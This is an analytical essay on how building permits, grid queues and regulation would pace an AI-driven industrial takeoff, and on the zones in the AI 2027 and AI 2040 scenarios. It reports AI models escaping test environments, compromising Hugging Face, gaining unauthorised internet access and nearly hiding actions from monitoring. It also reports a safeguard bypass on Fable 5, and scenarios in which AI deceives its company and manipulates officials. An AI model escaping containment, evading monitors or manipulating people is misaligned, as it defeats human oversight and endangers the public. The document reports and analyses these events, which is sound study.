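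Companies without this foresight would lose time in one of two ways. If they started filing only when the robots arrived, but filed for everything they would later want to build, growth would start four and a half years late and then run at full speed. If they filed only for what they could afford at the time, every round of growth would wait for the previous one. The delay equation would then apply in full, with a doubling time of 2.7 years, even though no steel sat idle.

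Early filing happens on a smaller scale. In Los Angeles, some investors buy land, obtain permits for a particular building and sell the two together. *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?* (Soltas and Gruber, 2026) compared listings of the same properties with and without permits and found that approval raised the price of vacant land by 50%. Of the projects on land without approval, 35% were finished within four years of the purchase. The share was about 10 percentage points higher for similar projects on preapproved land, where the investor had done most of the waiting instead of the developer.

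A similar market in preapproved factory sites could develop before a takeoff, and the high price of approved land would encourage it. The market would work less well if factory designs changed quickly, because the permits in Los Angeles are for specific buildings. A robot factory's design might be obsolete by the time its permit arrived four years later.

Even a modest stock of approved but unbuilt projects at the start of a takeoff would shorten the slow first doubling, because companies could build these while they waited for new permits. Glancy and colleagues found that construction responded more strongly to rising property prices in cities that already had more projects in planning.

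### When approval capacity is limited

Filing early doesn't help if authorities can approve only a fixed amount of new capital each year. Suppose that limit is 20% of the initial capital stock, and replacing old equipment needs no new approval. The first doubling takes five years. The second takes ten, because the economy has to add twice as much capital at the same yearly rate, and the third takes 20.

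Over time, such a limit restricts growth more than even a very long wait. Once it is growing steadily, an economy with a ten-year wait becomes about 11 times as large over 15 years, while an economy with the 20% limit becomes four times as large. After 30 years, the factors are about 124 and 7.

Authorities could expand their capacity. If annual approvals started at 20% of the initial stock and grew by 14% a year, roughly the recent growth in the number of grid connection agreements in Texas, the first doubling would take a little under four years and the second about four and a half. Doubling times would then lengthen toward 5.3 years, the time approvals take to double.

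A shortage of approval capacity would at first look like a fixed delay. Suppose that each year companies apply to build the equivalent of 80% of the initial stock and authorities approve the equivalent of 20%. After one year the backlog is 60% of the initial stock, which takes three years to clear. After two years it is 120%, which takes six. A forecaster who put the first year's three-year wait into the delay equation would predict a constant doubling time of about 2.2 years.

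In Texas, requests for grid connections have outrun approvals. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reported in June that large electricity users had requested 438 gigawatts of connections, almost 90% of it for data centers. By August the total had reached an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The governor ordered an audit of every data center in the queue, and the grid operator delayed its review of the first batch.

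Many of these requests may be speculative. Stanciuc (2026), in *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests and no idea how many*, puts requests across the United States at more than 700 gigawatts, ten times what data centers now consume, and reports that states have begun to charge for them. Fees and audits discourage developers from reserving places for projects they will never build. They would also make it more expensive for a company to file for 37 times what it is building now, a request that would look much like speculation to an official.

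An authority can also stop accepting applications, which makes early filing impossible. PJM, the eastern grid operator, closed its queue to new power plants in 2022. S&P Global (2026) reports that PJM cut its backlog from 424 gigawatts in 2023 to 31 in June 2026. But 715 new projects, totaling more than 200 gigawatts, then qualified for the first round of studies under its new rules. A developer who wanted to apply in 2023 had to wait for the queue to reopen before the ordinary wait could begin.

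### Refusals

Refusals delay projects even when companies can build elsewhere. Suppose authorities refuse half of all applications after a two-year review, and companies that are refused apply for another site with the same odds. The average project then waits four years. If its capital sits idle during the wait, the economy doubles every 2.3 years, compared with 1.8 if authorities had approved every application.

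Moving abroad would slow growth more at first, because the countries that allow the factories may start with little industry. Suppose countries with nine-tenths of the world's capital refuse all expansion, while the rest permit it with a half-year wait. Capital in the permissive countries doubles every 1.2 years, but world capital takes about four years to double because those countries start with a tenth of it. The next doubling of world capital takes only 1.7 years. By then the permissive countries own most of the world's capital, so the refusals elsewhere have little further effect on world growth. Investment from the refusing countries would shorten the first doubling.

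If companies cannot build elsewhere, refusals limit the total size of the economy. Suppose the land where authorities allow building has room for ten times today's capital. If approval takes half a year, the economy fills that land in just under four years and then stops growing, unless companies find ways to produce more on the same sites. If authorities close half of the land, growth stops 1.2 years sooner, but the doubling time until then stays the same, so a forecaster who looked only at the doubling time would see no effect from the closure until growth stopped.

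Refusing approval for something every factory needs can also stop growth, even while plenty of land remains. According to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026), data centers in Texas could be denied a grid connection if they fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community. A data center with a building permit but no connection would have to generate its own power or stay closed.

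### Two economies with different waits

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Suppose two economies of equal size have the same machines and are already growing at their steady rates, but one has an approval delay of half a year and the other a delay of four and a half years. After five years the first has grown about 19.5-fold and the second about 3.6-fold, so the first is about 5.5 times as large. After ten years it is about 30 times as large. The slower economy takes almost seven years longer to reach the size that the faster one reaches in five.

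The gap is larger if both start with no projects under way. After five years the faster economy has grown about 15-fold, while the slower one, whose first projects opened only half a year earlier, has grown by 40%. The faster economy is then almost 11 times as large. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* counts unfinished projects as part of an economy's capital, discounted for the time until they start producing. By that measure the slower economy is not as far behind as its output suggests, since it has several years of projects under way.

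### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that all output beyond current needs goes into new capital. If people consumed half of that output, *r* would fall to 0.4, and the doubling time with a wait of four and a half years would be 3.9 years instead of 2.7. The model also holds technology constant, although it would probably improve in a takeoff. Improvements would raise *r*, but they would shorten the doubling time much less with a long wait than with a short one, as the example of machines that reproduce ten times as fast shows.

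With only one or two kinds of capital, the model can't represent an economy in which mines, power lines and factories depend on each other and have different delays. It also leaves out the slower growth that Binder finds while today's economy builds up its heavy industry.

The model holds the wait fixed however fast the economy grows. Authorities that wanted the new factories could shorten it by hiring staff or waiving reviews, but residents facing a yearly doubling of construction might demand a longer wait. If opposition raised the wait from half a year to four and a half years, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 to 2.7 years, and physical growth would fall from 81% a year to 29%.

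## Why software progress may escape the delays that slow construction

Approval delays slow an economy that has to build new factories and power plants to grow. A company that improves its AI on chips it already owns doesn't have to build anything, so software might keep advancing while construction is delayed. Scott Alexander, who worked on the very fast takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, made this argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a 2025 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

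### The argument and its premises

Alexander thinks software progress can overcome the shortage of computing power that a skeptic would expect to slow AI. In the skeptic's view, factory build times and regulations limit how quickly AI can change the economy, so each slightly better AI has to wait for the economy to produce more chips before the next improvement, and the takeoff lasts decades. If software gets past the shortage, the result would be "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged", and only then would construction and regulation start to matter.

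The argument has three premises:

1. AI can improve its own algorithms on existing hardware.
2. This work needs no new site, permit or grid connection.
3. Few people outside the company have to agree to it, or even know about it.

Alexander estimates that better algorithms account for about half of AI's progress since 2020. If AI made algorithmic progress ten times faster while the supply of hardware stopped growing, overall progress would be five times as fast. Algorithmic progress would only have to double in speed to make up for a complete halt in new hardware. A freeze on data center construction would then barely slow AI, unless the faster research itself needed more chips.

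The third premise depends on speed and secrecy. Alexander expects companies to release few new models during the fastest stretch of progress, because they would rather use their computing power for research. He expects this stretch to last about a year, too short for a public campaign or new legislation. Safety would then depend on a company's leaders, safety researchers and other staff. National security officials could also object, but he doubts they would.

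### Technical reasons for the same sequence

Forethought also expects software to take off before industry, but its reasons would apply even in a country without permits. AI can learn cognitive work from documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings, while data about physical tasks are expensive to gather. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work does, and copying a trained model is far quicker than building factories and robots.

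The technical reasons for construction to lag behind software don't depend on anyone's consent. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that people might choose not to automate all physical labor, but software would still come first if everyone wanted full automation. These reasons would also remain if a government abolished its permit rules, so software pulling ahead of construction would not show that permits were responsible.

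The technical lag between automating cognitive work and automating physical work could be short. Binder argues that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and have lacked only a controller that could see and think. He thinks an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. If so, companies would want new robot factories soon after AI matched people at cognitive work, and waiting for permission to build them would account for more of the remaining delay.

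Some physical gains could also avoid construction permits. In Forethought's scenario for an industrial explosion, AI first directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it can advise them in real time. Forethought roughly estimates that better-performing workers, better-run firms and more people in manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. Part of that increase could come from existing plants, which would not require rezoning farmland, though workers might object to constant monitoring.

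### How much AI has sped up AI research

AI has already taken over much of the coding in AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that most people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he concludes that AI can automate a major part of AI research and development. Anthropic estimated in June that people made a single-digit percentage of the decisions about its research direction, but added that no AI had yet designed its own successor without human help (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*).

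Faster coding hasn't clearly led to faster progress, though. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. He may have been describing newer work, or a contribution too gradual to change the trend.

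In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could come up with new research ideas by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. One task is a small sample, and models are improving quickly. Still, the result suggests that automated coding might not speed up research much, because somebody still has to work out what to try.

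### Whether computing power limits research

Even an AI with excellent ideas has to test them, and experiments use chips. Skeptics therefore argue that a fixed stock of hardware would hold back algorithmic progress no matter how many AI researchers a company ran. AI that was smarter than people might design experiments that need fewer chips, but progress would have to reach that point first.

Alexander accepts that this would slow research but doubts that it would stop a takeoff. He argues, for example, that researchers who think faster must get something done sooner, even if hiring more of them wouldn't help. The *AI 2027* team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no additional computing power, and most answered "somewhat faster". Alexander expects such small gains to compound. They may, but none of the respondents had experienced the situation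 they were asked about, and "somewhat" could mean anything from a slight speedup to the doubling that would offset a halt in new hardware.

In the weak-link equation, the maximum speed of research depends heavily on ρ. Suppose research needs thinking and computing power in equal measure, and computing power stays fixed. If ρ is −0.5, the value Davidson uses for the economy, ten times as much thinking would make research about 2.3 times as fast, and unlimited thinking would make it four times as fast. If ρ is −0.2, unlimited thinking would make it 32 times as fast. Better algorithms could raise either limit by reducing the computing power each experiment needs, unless the important experiments have to be as large as the biggest training runs.

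Google DeepMind's October report offers some support for the skeptics. The company credited the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organizational investment. But people still did much of the work on that model, so its score is weak evidence about fully automated research.

Whether software progress can escape permitting delays depends on whether research needs ever more computing power, which is disputed. If it does, companies will have to keep opening data centers, and the zoning votes and grid connections that delay factories will also delay progress on algorithms.

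### Permission already granted

A software-only takeoff would need no new permission because it would run in existing data centers, whose owners have already obtained land, building permits and grid connections.

Computing power can keep growing under permits already granted, because approved projects keep opening and operators can replace old chips with more efficient ones in the same building without drawing more power. Opponents would therefore have to act early. Since a data center takes one to three years to build, a campaign that blocked new approvals at the start of a one-year takeoff would have little effect on the computing power available during it. The same campaign two years earlier could have a large effect. If the takeoff lasted five years, blocking new approvals at the start would still affect most of it.

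### Permits and prohibitions

Construction generally needs legal permission before it can start, while software development can proceed unless a law forbids it. Slow institutions therefore delay construction but let software development continue. If an agency takes three years to review a factory, construction can't begin until the review ends, but companies can keep training AI while a legislature spends three years writing a rule about it. A neighbor may be able to delay a construction project with a lawsuit, while an opponent of AI training usually has to persuade a government to pass a new rule.

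American state laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI, take up these companies' time but don't make them wait for a state's approval before training a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks and give companies 72 hours to report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

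These laws may also apply less fully to models that a company does not release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law. Its risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released, but they cover internal use only in some cases, to assess the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

This difference between software and construction could also give different countries an advantage at different stages. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI but still achieve industrial dominance. One possible reason is that they might face fewer obstacles to construction.

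### Government action in 2026: mostly on release

A government can forbid software much faster than it can usually approve a factory. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Three days later, an export control order barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government was concerned about a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities.

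For 18 days, the order worked like a permit requirement. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the June 30 letter that ended it, in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic it no longer needed a license to share the models abroad or with foreign nationals in the United States. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The department lifted it after Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models before broad release.

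The order stopped release, but its effect on development is less certain. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order also covered the company's foreign employees, so it could have kept some researchers from using the company's best models. Neither of Anthropic's posts mentions a slowdown in research. The company warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new deployments, but it did not say that training would halt too.

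Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A company loses customers and revenue under such restrictions, and could eventually have less money for chips. But it can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, as Alexander expected companies to do during a takeoff.

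The president was unwilling to go further, saying on September 29 that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*). The same day, he and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the findings. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the accord leaves open whether these steps should later become law.

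### OpenAI's pauses: development slowed too

OpenAI slowed its own research more directly. In July, its models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, it found that its unreleased model Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired behavior, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI acknowledged that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

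OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on October 1. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra during the pause because its safety "didn't quite meet the bar". That delay restrained release, although it came from the same safety concerns.

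The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If they had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, they would have delayed it by about 7% of a year. The actual delay could have been shorter, because other research continued, or longer, because some work remained on hold after the August pause. Either way, the delay was short compared with the years a power plant waits for a grid connection.

No government ordered these pauses. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for models with critical capabilities, whether or not the company planned to release them. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) added a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. This review is a kind of permit that the company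 issues to itself under rules it can change.

Safety measures can also slow research without pausing it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If computing power limits research, the slowdown lasts as long as the monitoring does.

### How private software development really is

These incidents weaken the premise that few outsiders need to know. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its AI agents, according to Reuters. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Models with internet access can cause harm outside a company before their release, which gives outsiders a reason to demand a say.

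Alexander was right that hacking would bring governments in early. He expected national security officials not to intervene during a takeoff, but in June they did intervene. They restricted who could use a finished model but left Anthropic free to train the next one. The evidence from 2026 therefore supports only a partial escape from politics, in which developers need little outside consent to continue research but governments can quickly stop them from releasing the results.

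A rule requiring approval before each new round of training would delay software progress too. Suppose a company develops a new generation of AI every three months, and a regulator takes one month to review each generation before work on the next can start. A takeoff of four generations would last 16 months instead of 12. If AI shortened development to one week per generation, the same review would make each cycle more than five times as long. But if the company needed approval only for release, it could start on the next generation during the review and lose no research time.

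## Scenario forecasts: rules waived in zones, or used to set the pace

Scenarios are forecasts written as dated stories. A growth model can leave out building permits without an obvious gap, but a scenario writer who wants robots to leave a factory in a given month has to decide how the factory got permission to open. In the 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, governments waive the rules inside special economic zones so that robots can multiply quickly. Governments in the group's 2026 scenario use similar zones for the opposite purpose, to keep robots from multiplying too quickly.

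Leopold Aschenbrenner had already forecast growth on this scale in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes his view that growth could reach "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year" by the end of the decade. The paper compares this with slower forecasts, including one by Korinek and Suh in which full automation takes 20 years and growth rises from about 2% a year to 18%.

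Permits could take much longer at the low end of Aschenbrenner's range than at the high end. In the delay equation, machines that reproduce at a rate of 0.8 a year can sustain 30% annual growth even if every factory waits about four years. Two doublings a year would require a rate of about 1.4 even with no wait, roughly the rate Binder calculates for plants that never stop. With a two-year wait, the rate would have to be about 22.

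### *AI 2027*: zones without red tape

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by December. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, though its members' median estimates were somewhat later. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast.

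In mid-2026, China sets up the story's first zone for its leading AI company at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where electricity is already available. The story later splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps racing and one in which it slows down to make its AI safer. Both countries create zones for robot factories in either ending.

In the race ending, they do so in 2028 to speed up a military buildup. AI plans production in the zones, and "red tape is waived". Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs come for the high pay and take instructions from the AI through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. On its own, the zone economy would double in about a year. Trade with the ordinary economy makes it grow faster, because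 it can buy or scavenge what it can't yet make.

Production starts in converted factories. The AI Futures Project took the idea from the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. In its scenario, conversion is about five times faster because superintelligent AI directs every worker and supplier. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion and starts buying car factories. American plants make about a million cars a month, so the group estimates that a tenth of the plants could make 100,000 robots a month. The two governments announce their zones in February 2028, and factories there are running by May.

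Buying a working factory can also avoid approval delays, since its permits and grid connection come with it. The company might still need approval for a new use, but that should usually take less time than starting on an empty site. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives the usual construction time for a new factory as 10 to 12 months in China, with a minimum of six to nine, and more than two years in most Western countries.

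The one-year doubling time is based partly on a comparison with a car factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The AI Futures Project compares the plant's floor area with the Empire State Building's and estimates that the plant weighs well under a million tons, so it produces its own weight in less than a year. But the plant assembles steel, glass and batteries that other factories made, and those factories would have to double too. Binder's calculation includes the suppliers and gives 1.2 years, which supports the figure better. But he also based his construction times partly on the Shanghai plant, so both estimates rely on one unusually fast project.

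At that rate, the zones would make another 100 million robots by about the end of 2031. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years. He cites Waymo, whose self-driving technology basically works but still needs years to spread, partly because factories and regulatory approval take time.

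### How much the waiver matters

The delay equation gives a rough estimate of how much the waiver speeds up growth in the zones. If new capital takes half a year on average to start producing, a one-year doubling time requires a reproduction rate of about 0.98 a year. Adding a two-year review to every round of building would lengthen the doubling time to about 1.8 years.

The effect on the story would be even greater, because no applications are pending when the zones open. Factories that applied in mid-2028 would get their permits in mid-2030, around when the AI in the race ending kills almost everyone. Until then, the AI would have to rely on converted factories. The scenario's dates therefore depend on the waiver.

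Companies in a zone eventually need more land. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the first zones are overcrowded by late 2029, and governments create more around the world. The group calls this "not a hard sell" because early investors have become trillionaires. By early 2030 robots have filled the new zones and large parts of the ocean. The AI then gets permission to expand into areas where people live, which the group thinks would have met resistance earlier, before AI had captured governments and the media. Companies in a zone don't need a permit for each factory, but unless they build more densely, each doubling requires a government to give them as much land as they already use.

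Rules still slow progress outside the zones. In the race ending, new medicines arrive weekly and pass through the FDA, the American drug regulator, faster than ever but at a pace the group still calls "excruciatingly slow". In the slowdown ending, superintelligent AI helps the FDA review them. Drugs would plausibly face longer delays than robots, because a government can put a robot factory in a desert, but a medicine has to reach patients everywhere, and a clinical trial can't go faster than the patients' bodies respond. The governments in the story also have a military reason to hurry the factories.

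### How the story gets past public opposition

In *AI 2027*, the public dislikes AI well before the zones appear. In July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. In October, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's AI may be working against the company. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, this opposition fails partly because events move so fast. By the time rival companies lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain, it already has the president's support. Officials know AI is unpopular, but they believe stopping would mean losing to China, so they offer job training and unemployment insurance and carry on. After the leak, the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect AI.

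That AI then designs a successor that advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals. Many readers doubt that AI could be extraordinarily persuasive, but the AI Futures Project says the plot would work even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The government also spends so generously on the transition that people are happy for AI to replace them.

In the slowdown ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, but the zones open anyway. In March 2028, most voters want AI to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval is around −20%. All the presidential candidates promise to win the race with China and to stay safe. In May, the president releases a superhuman AI secretly instructed to improve public opinion of AI. A treaty with China then makes the vice president more popular, and he wins the election.

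The opposition in both endings is mostly national and focuses on OpenBrain, job losses and the danger of AI itself. But states, counties and landowners can delay a factory without a national majority. To open zones within three months, a president would need the power to override them, and opponents could ask a judge to stop the construction. Superhuman lobbying could help persuade legislators and perhaps county councils. The military emergency could help in court, but the scenario would be more convincing if it explained which law the president used.

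Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also expects regulatory barriers to give way, because the economic rewards of expanding power and chip production would be so large. It argues, much as Binder does, that only a few countries need to allow this expansion, though growth would start more slowly if those countries had little industry.

### Alexander's defense of the zones, and his doubts

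Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers zones a natural solution once superintelligent AI exists in an otherwise unchanged economy. On Astral Codex Ten, he suggests giving the AIs some land, even a desert, and letting them cover it with factories without the usual rules. A desert has few neighbors to object, but it may also have few power lines, so the zone would have to generate its own electricity or wait for lines that cross other people's land.

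Alexander thinks early production might have to happen in existing car factories, probably in or near Detroit, with human workers in an ordinary city. He sees zones mainly as the next stage, although he suggests that small ones covering a few city blocks might help with early production. Those would be much harder to set up than a desert zone because neighbors would have to put up with the factories.

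He expects the AIs to get money, government support and factories. Investors would want a share in a superintelligence, and in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all American car companies combined, excluding Tesla. He expects government support to come from rivalry with China. He thinks that if full automation meant growth of 50% a year and halfhearted automation meant 25%, delaying by more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide".

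The situation in his example is less urgent than that. A country growing at 50% a year would take almost four years to become twice as large as a rival that started at the same size and grew at 25%. That leaves time for some review of new factories, but not for waits as long as those American power lines now face. Leaders might still panic, particularly if the faster country put most of its new output into weapons.

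Alexander himself has doubts about the speed of the industrial buildup. His historical example is Willow Run, a bomber plant that the American government asked Ford to build during the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and government support, and it could draw on its existing capacity to build and staff factories. *AI 2027* assumes that if officials in the 1940s could convert industry in three years, superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander says he can object only on the basis of "vague heuristics", and he credits the other forecasters with having done their research.

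### *AI 2040*: permits that set the pace

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI research and delay superintelligence by ten years, to 2040. They pause development in the mid-2030s, once AI matches top human experts.

AI at that level can still run an industrial explosion. The treaty countries therefore confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that all of them monitor, and cap the growth of robots and computing power at fourfold a year. Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan but is not a listed co-author, gives the main reason in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the United States grew at 150% a year and China at 100%, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years, and the United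 States could crush its rival. In 2025 he used a similar gap to explain why governments would waive the rules, but in this plan the fear of such a gap leads them to accept a common limit.

Monitors in the zones could also catch someone using medical technology to make a biological weapon, and Alexander points out that zones keep a 200-story factory out of people's backyards. Unlike the zones in *AI 2027*, which have fewer rules than the rest of the country, these zones combine permission to build with much closer supervision.

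Companies need a permit for each robot and can trade permits. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. A robot permit costs about $200,000. The high price means that regulation is limiting growth, because permits would cost almost nothing if companies didn't want more robots than the cap allowed. At Binder's assumed price of $30,000 per robot, a permit would cost more than six times as much as the robot.

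Growth stays explosive because the cap is a percentage rather than a fixed number of approvals a year. At fourfold growth a year, 80 million robots would become 320 million after one year and 1.28 billion after two. Rodriguez and Cox report that GDP growth in the scenario reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33. A reader commenting on the announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. Half that rate would still exceed the usual threshold for explosive growth.

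Approvals also have to quadruple every year, compared with growth of about 14% a year in Texas grid agreements. Permits make this easier than reviewing each project, because a government can auction a million permits about as quickly as a thousand. But inspectors still have to monitor the zones, probably with a lot of help from AI, and the zones need more land.

According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer hardware were on track to roughly double from its current level, the plan might also require tradable permits for those chips. Without permits, somebody could gather enough of them to train a dangerous AI in secret.

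*AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that governments use the auction proceeds to pay every citizen a dividend. Selling 80 million permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 a year when it starts in 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The dividend would give voters a direct interest in the robot economy, which could reduce political resistance, but they might also demand a looser cap if more permits meant more income.

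### Whether the caps would bind, and whether countries could agree on them

The cap limits growth only if robots would otherwise multiply faster than fourfold a year. Some estimates of unrestricted growth are slower than that:

| Limit or estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Plan A's cap of fourfold growth a year | 6 months |
| The cap as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, one doubling a year | 12 months |
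| Zones in *AI 2027*, without outside trade | About 12 months |
| Binder, whole economy at emergency utilization | 14 months |
| Epoch AI, production of four-legged robots after a surge in demand | 5 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, production of more established robot types after a surge in demand | 10 to 16 months |

Epoch AI based its figures on earlier surges such as wartime mobilization and drone production after the invasion of Ukraine, so they don't include help from expert-level AI. The number of robots could also grow faster than the economy while companies are still converting existing factories. But if Binder's estimate is about right, a fourfold cap would mostly matter early on. After that, construction would again be the main limit, and permit delays would matter little. A cap of one doubling a year would be much more likely to keep limiting growth.

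The permit price may be too low for the world the plan describes. At Binder's figure of about $260,000 of value a year, a robot would earn back a $200,000 permit in nine months. Companies that expected to use the robot for several years would bid much more. The price could stay near $200,000 if robots became so common that their work lost most of its value, but then they would contribute less to growth. A higher price wouldn't reduce the number of robots, which the cap sets, but it would mean the cap was holding back more growth than the plan suggests.

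The United States and China would probably find the robot caps the hardest part of the treaty to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to divide the permits. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to a limit based on existing numbers because it would preserve that lead. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project notes that many of the scenario's robots don't move around and are closer to machine tools. A country could get around a narrow definition by building more of these machines.

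Disputes like these could delay the more urgent limits on AI research. The two countries could sign those limits first and leave robots for a later agreement, though voters might demand limits on robots sooner if they were losing their jobs. Within the United States, one party might want low caps to protect jobs and the other high caps to create wealth, which would make any agreed cap harder to keep after an election.

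Another commenter on the announcement thought the plan relied on an unstated political assumption that by 2028 leaders will already see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can manage only together with China. The commenter asked why a government that believed this would leave AI in private hands instead of taking over the companies.

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect its Plan A to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* gives the range as 3% to 15% and says the authors consider a continued race more likely, at 25% to 50%. The two ranges for Plan A may differ because of a revision, since Lawfare mentions that Kokotajlo has changed his estimate.

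## What existing and proposed economic zones show

In one of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, robot factories are running about three months after governments announce special zones for them. *Toward economically dynamic special economic zones in emerging countries* (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019) reports that the number of real zones worldwide rose from 176 in 1986 to about 3,500 twenty years later. Most of the zones compared in the paper grew about as fast as the country around them. There is little sign yet that newer zones for AI data centers have sped up construction.

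### What a zone can suspend

In an economic zone, a government can suspend only the rules it controls. Zones commonly exempt companies from import duties on machinery and from some corporate and local taxes. Some relax labor law, and many have a single office that handles a company's dealings with the state.

Other constraints come from outside the zone. A factory in the zone still depends on power lines and roads that run through other people's land, and its neighbors can still sue in ordinary courts. If a national government creates the zone, state or local permit requirements may also apply.

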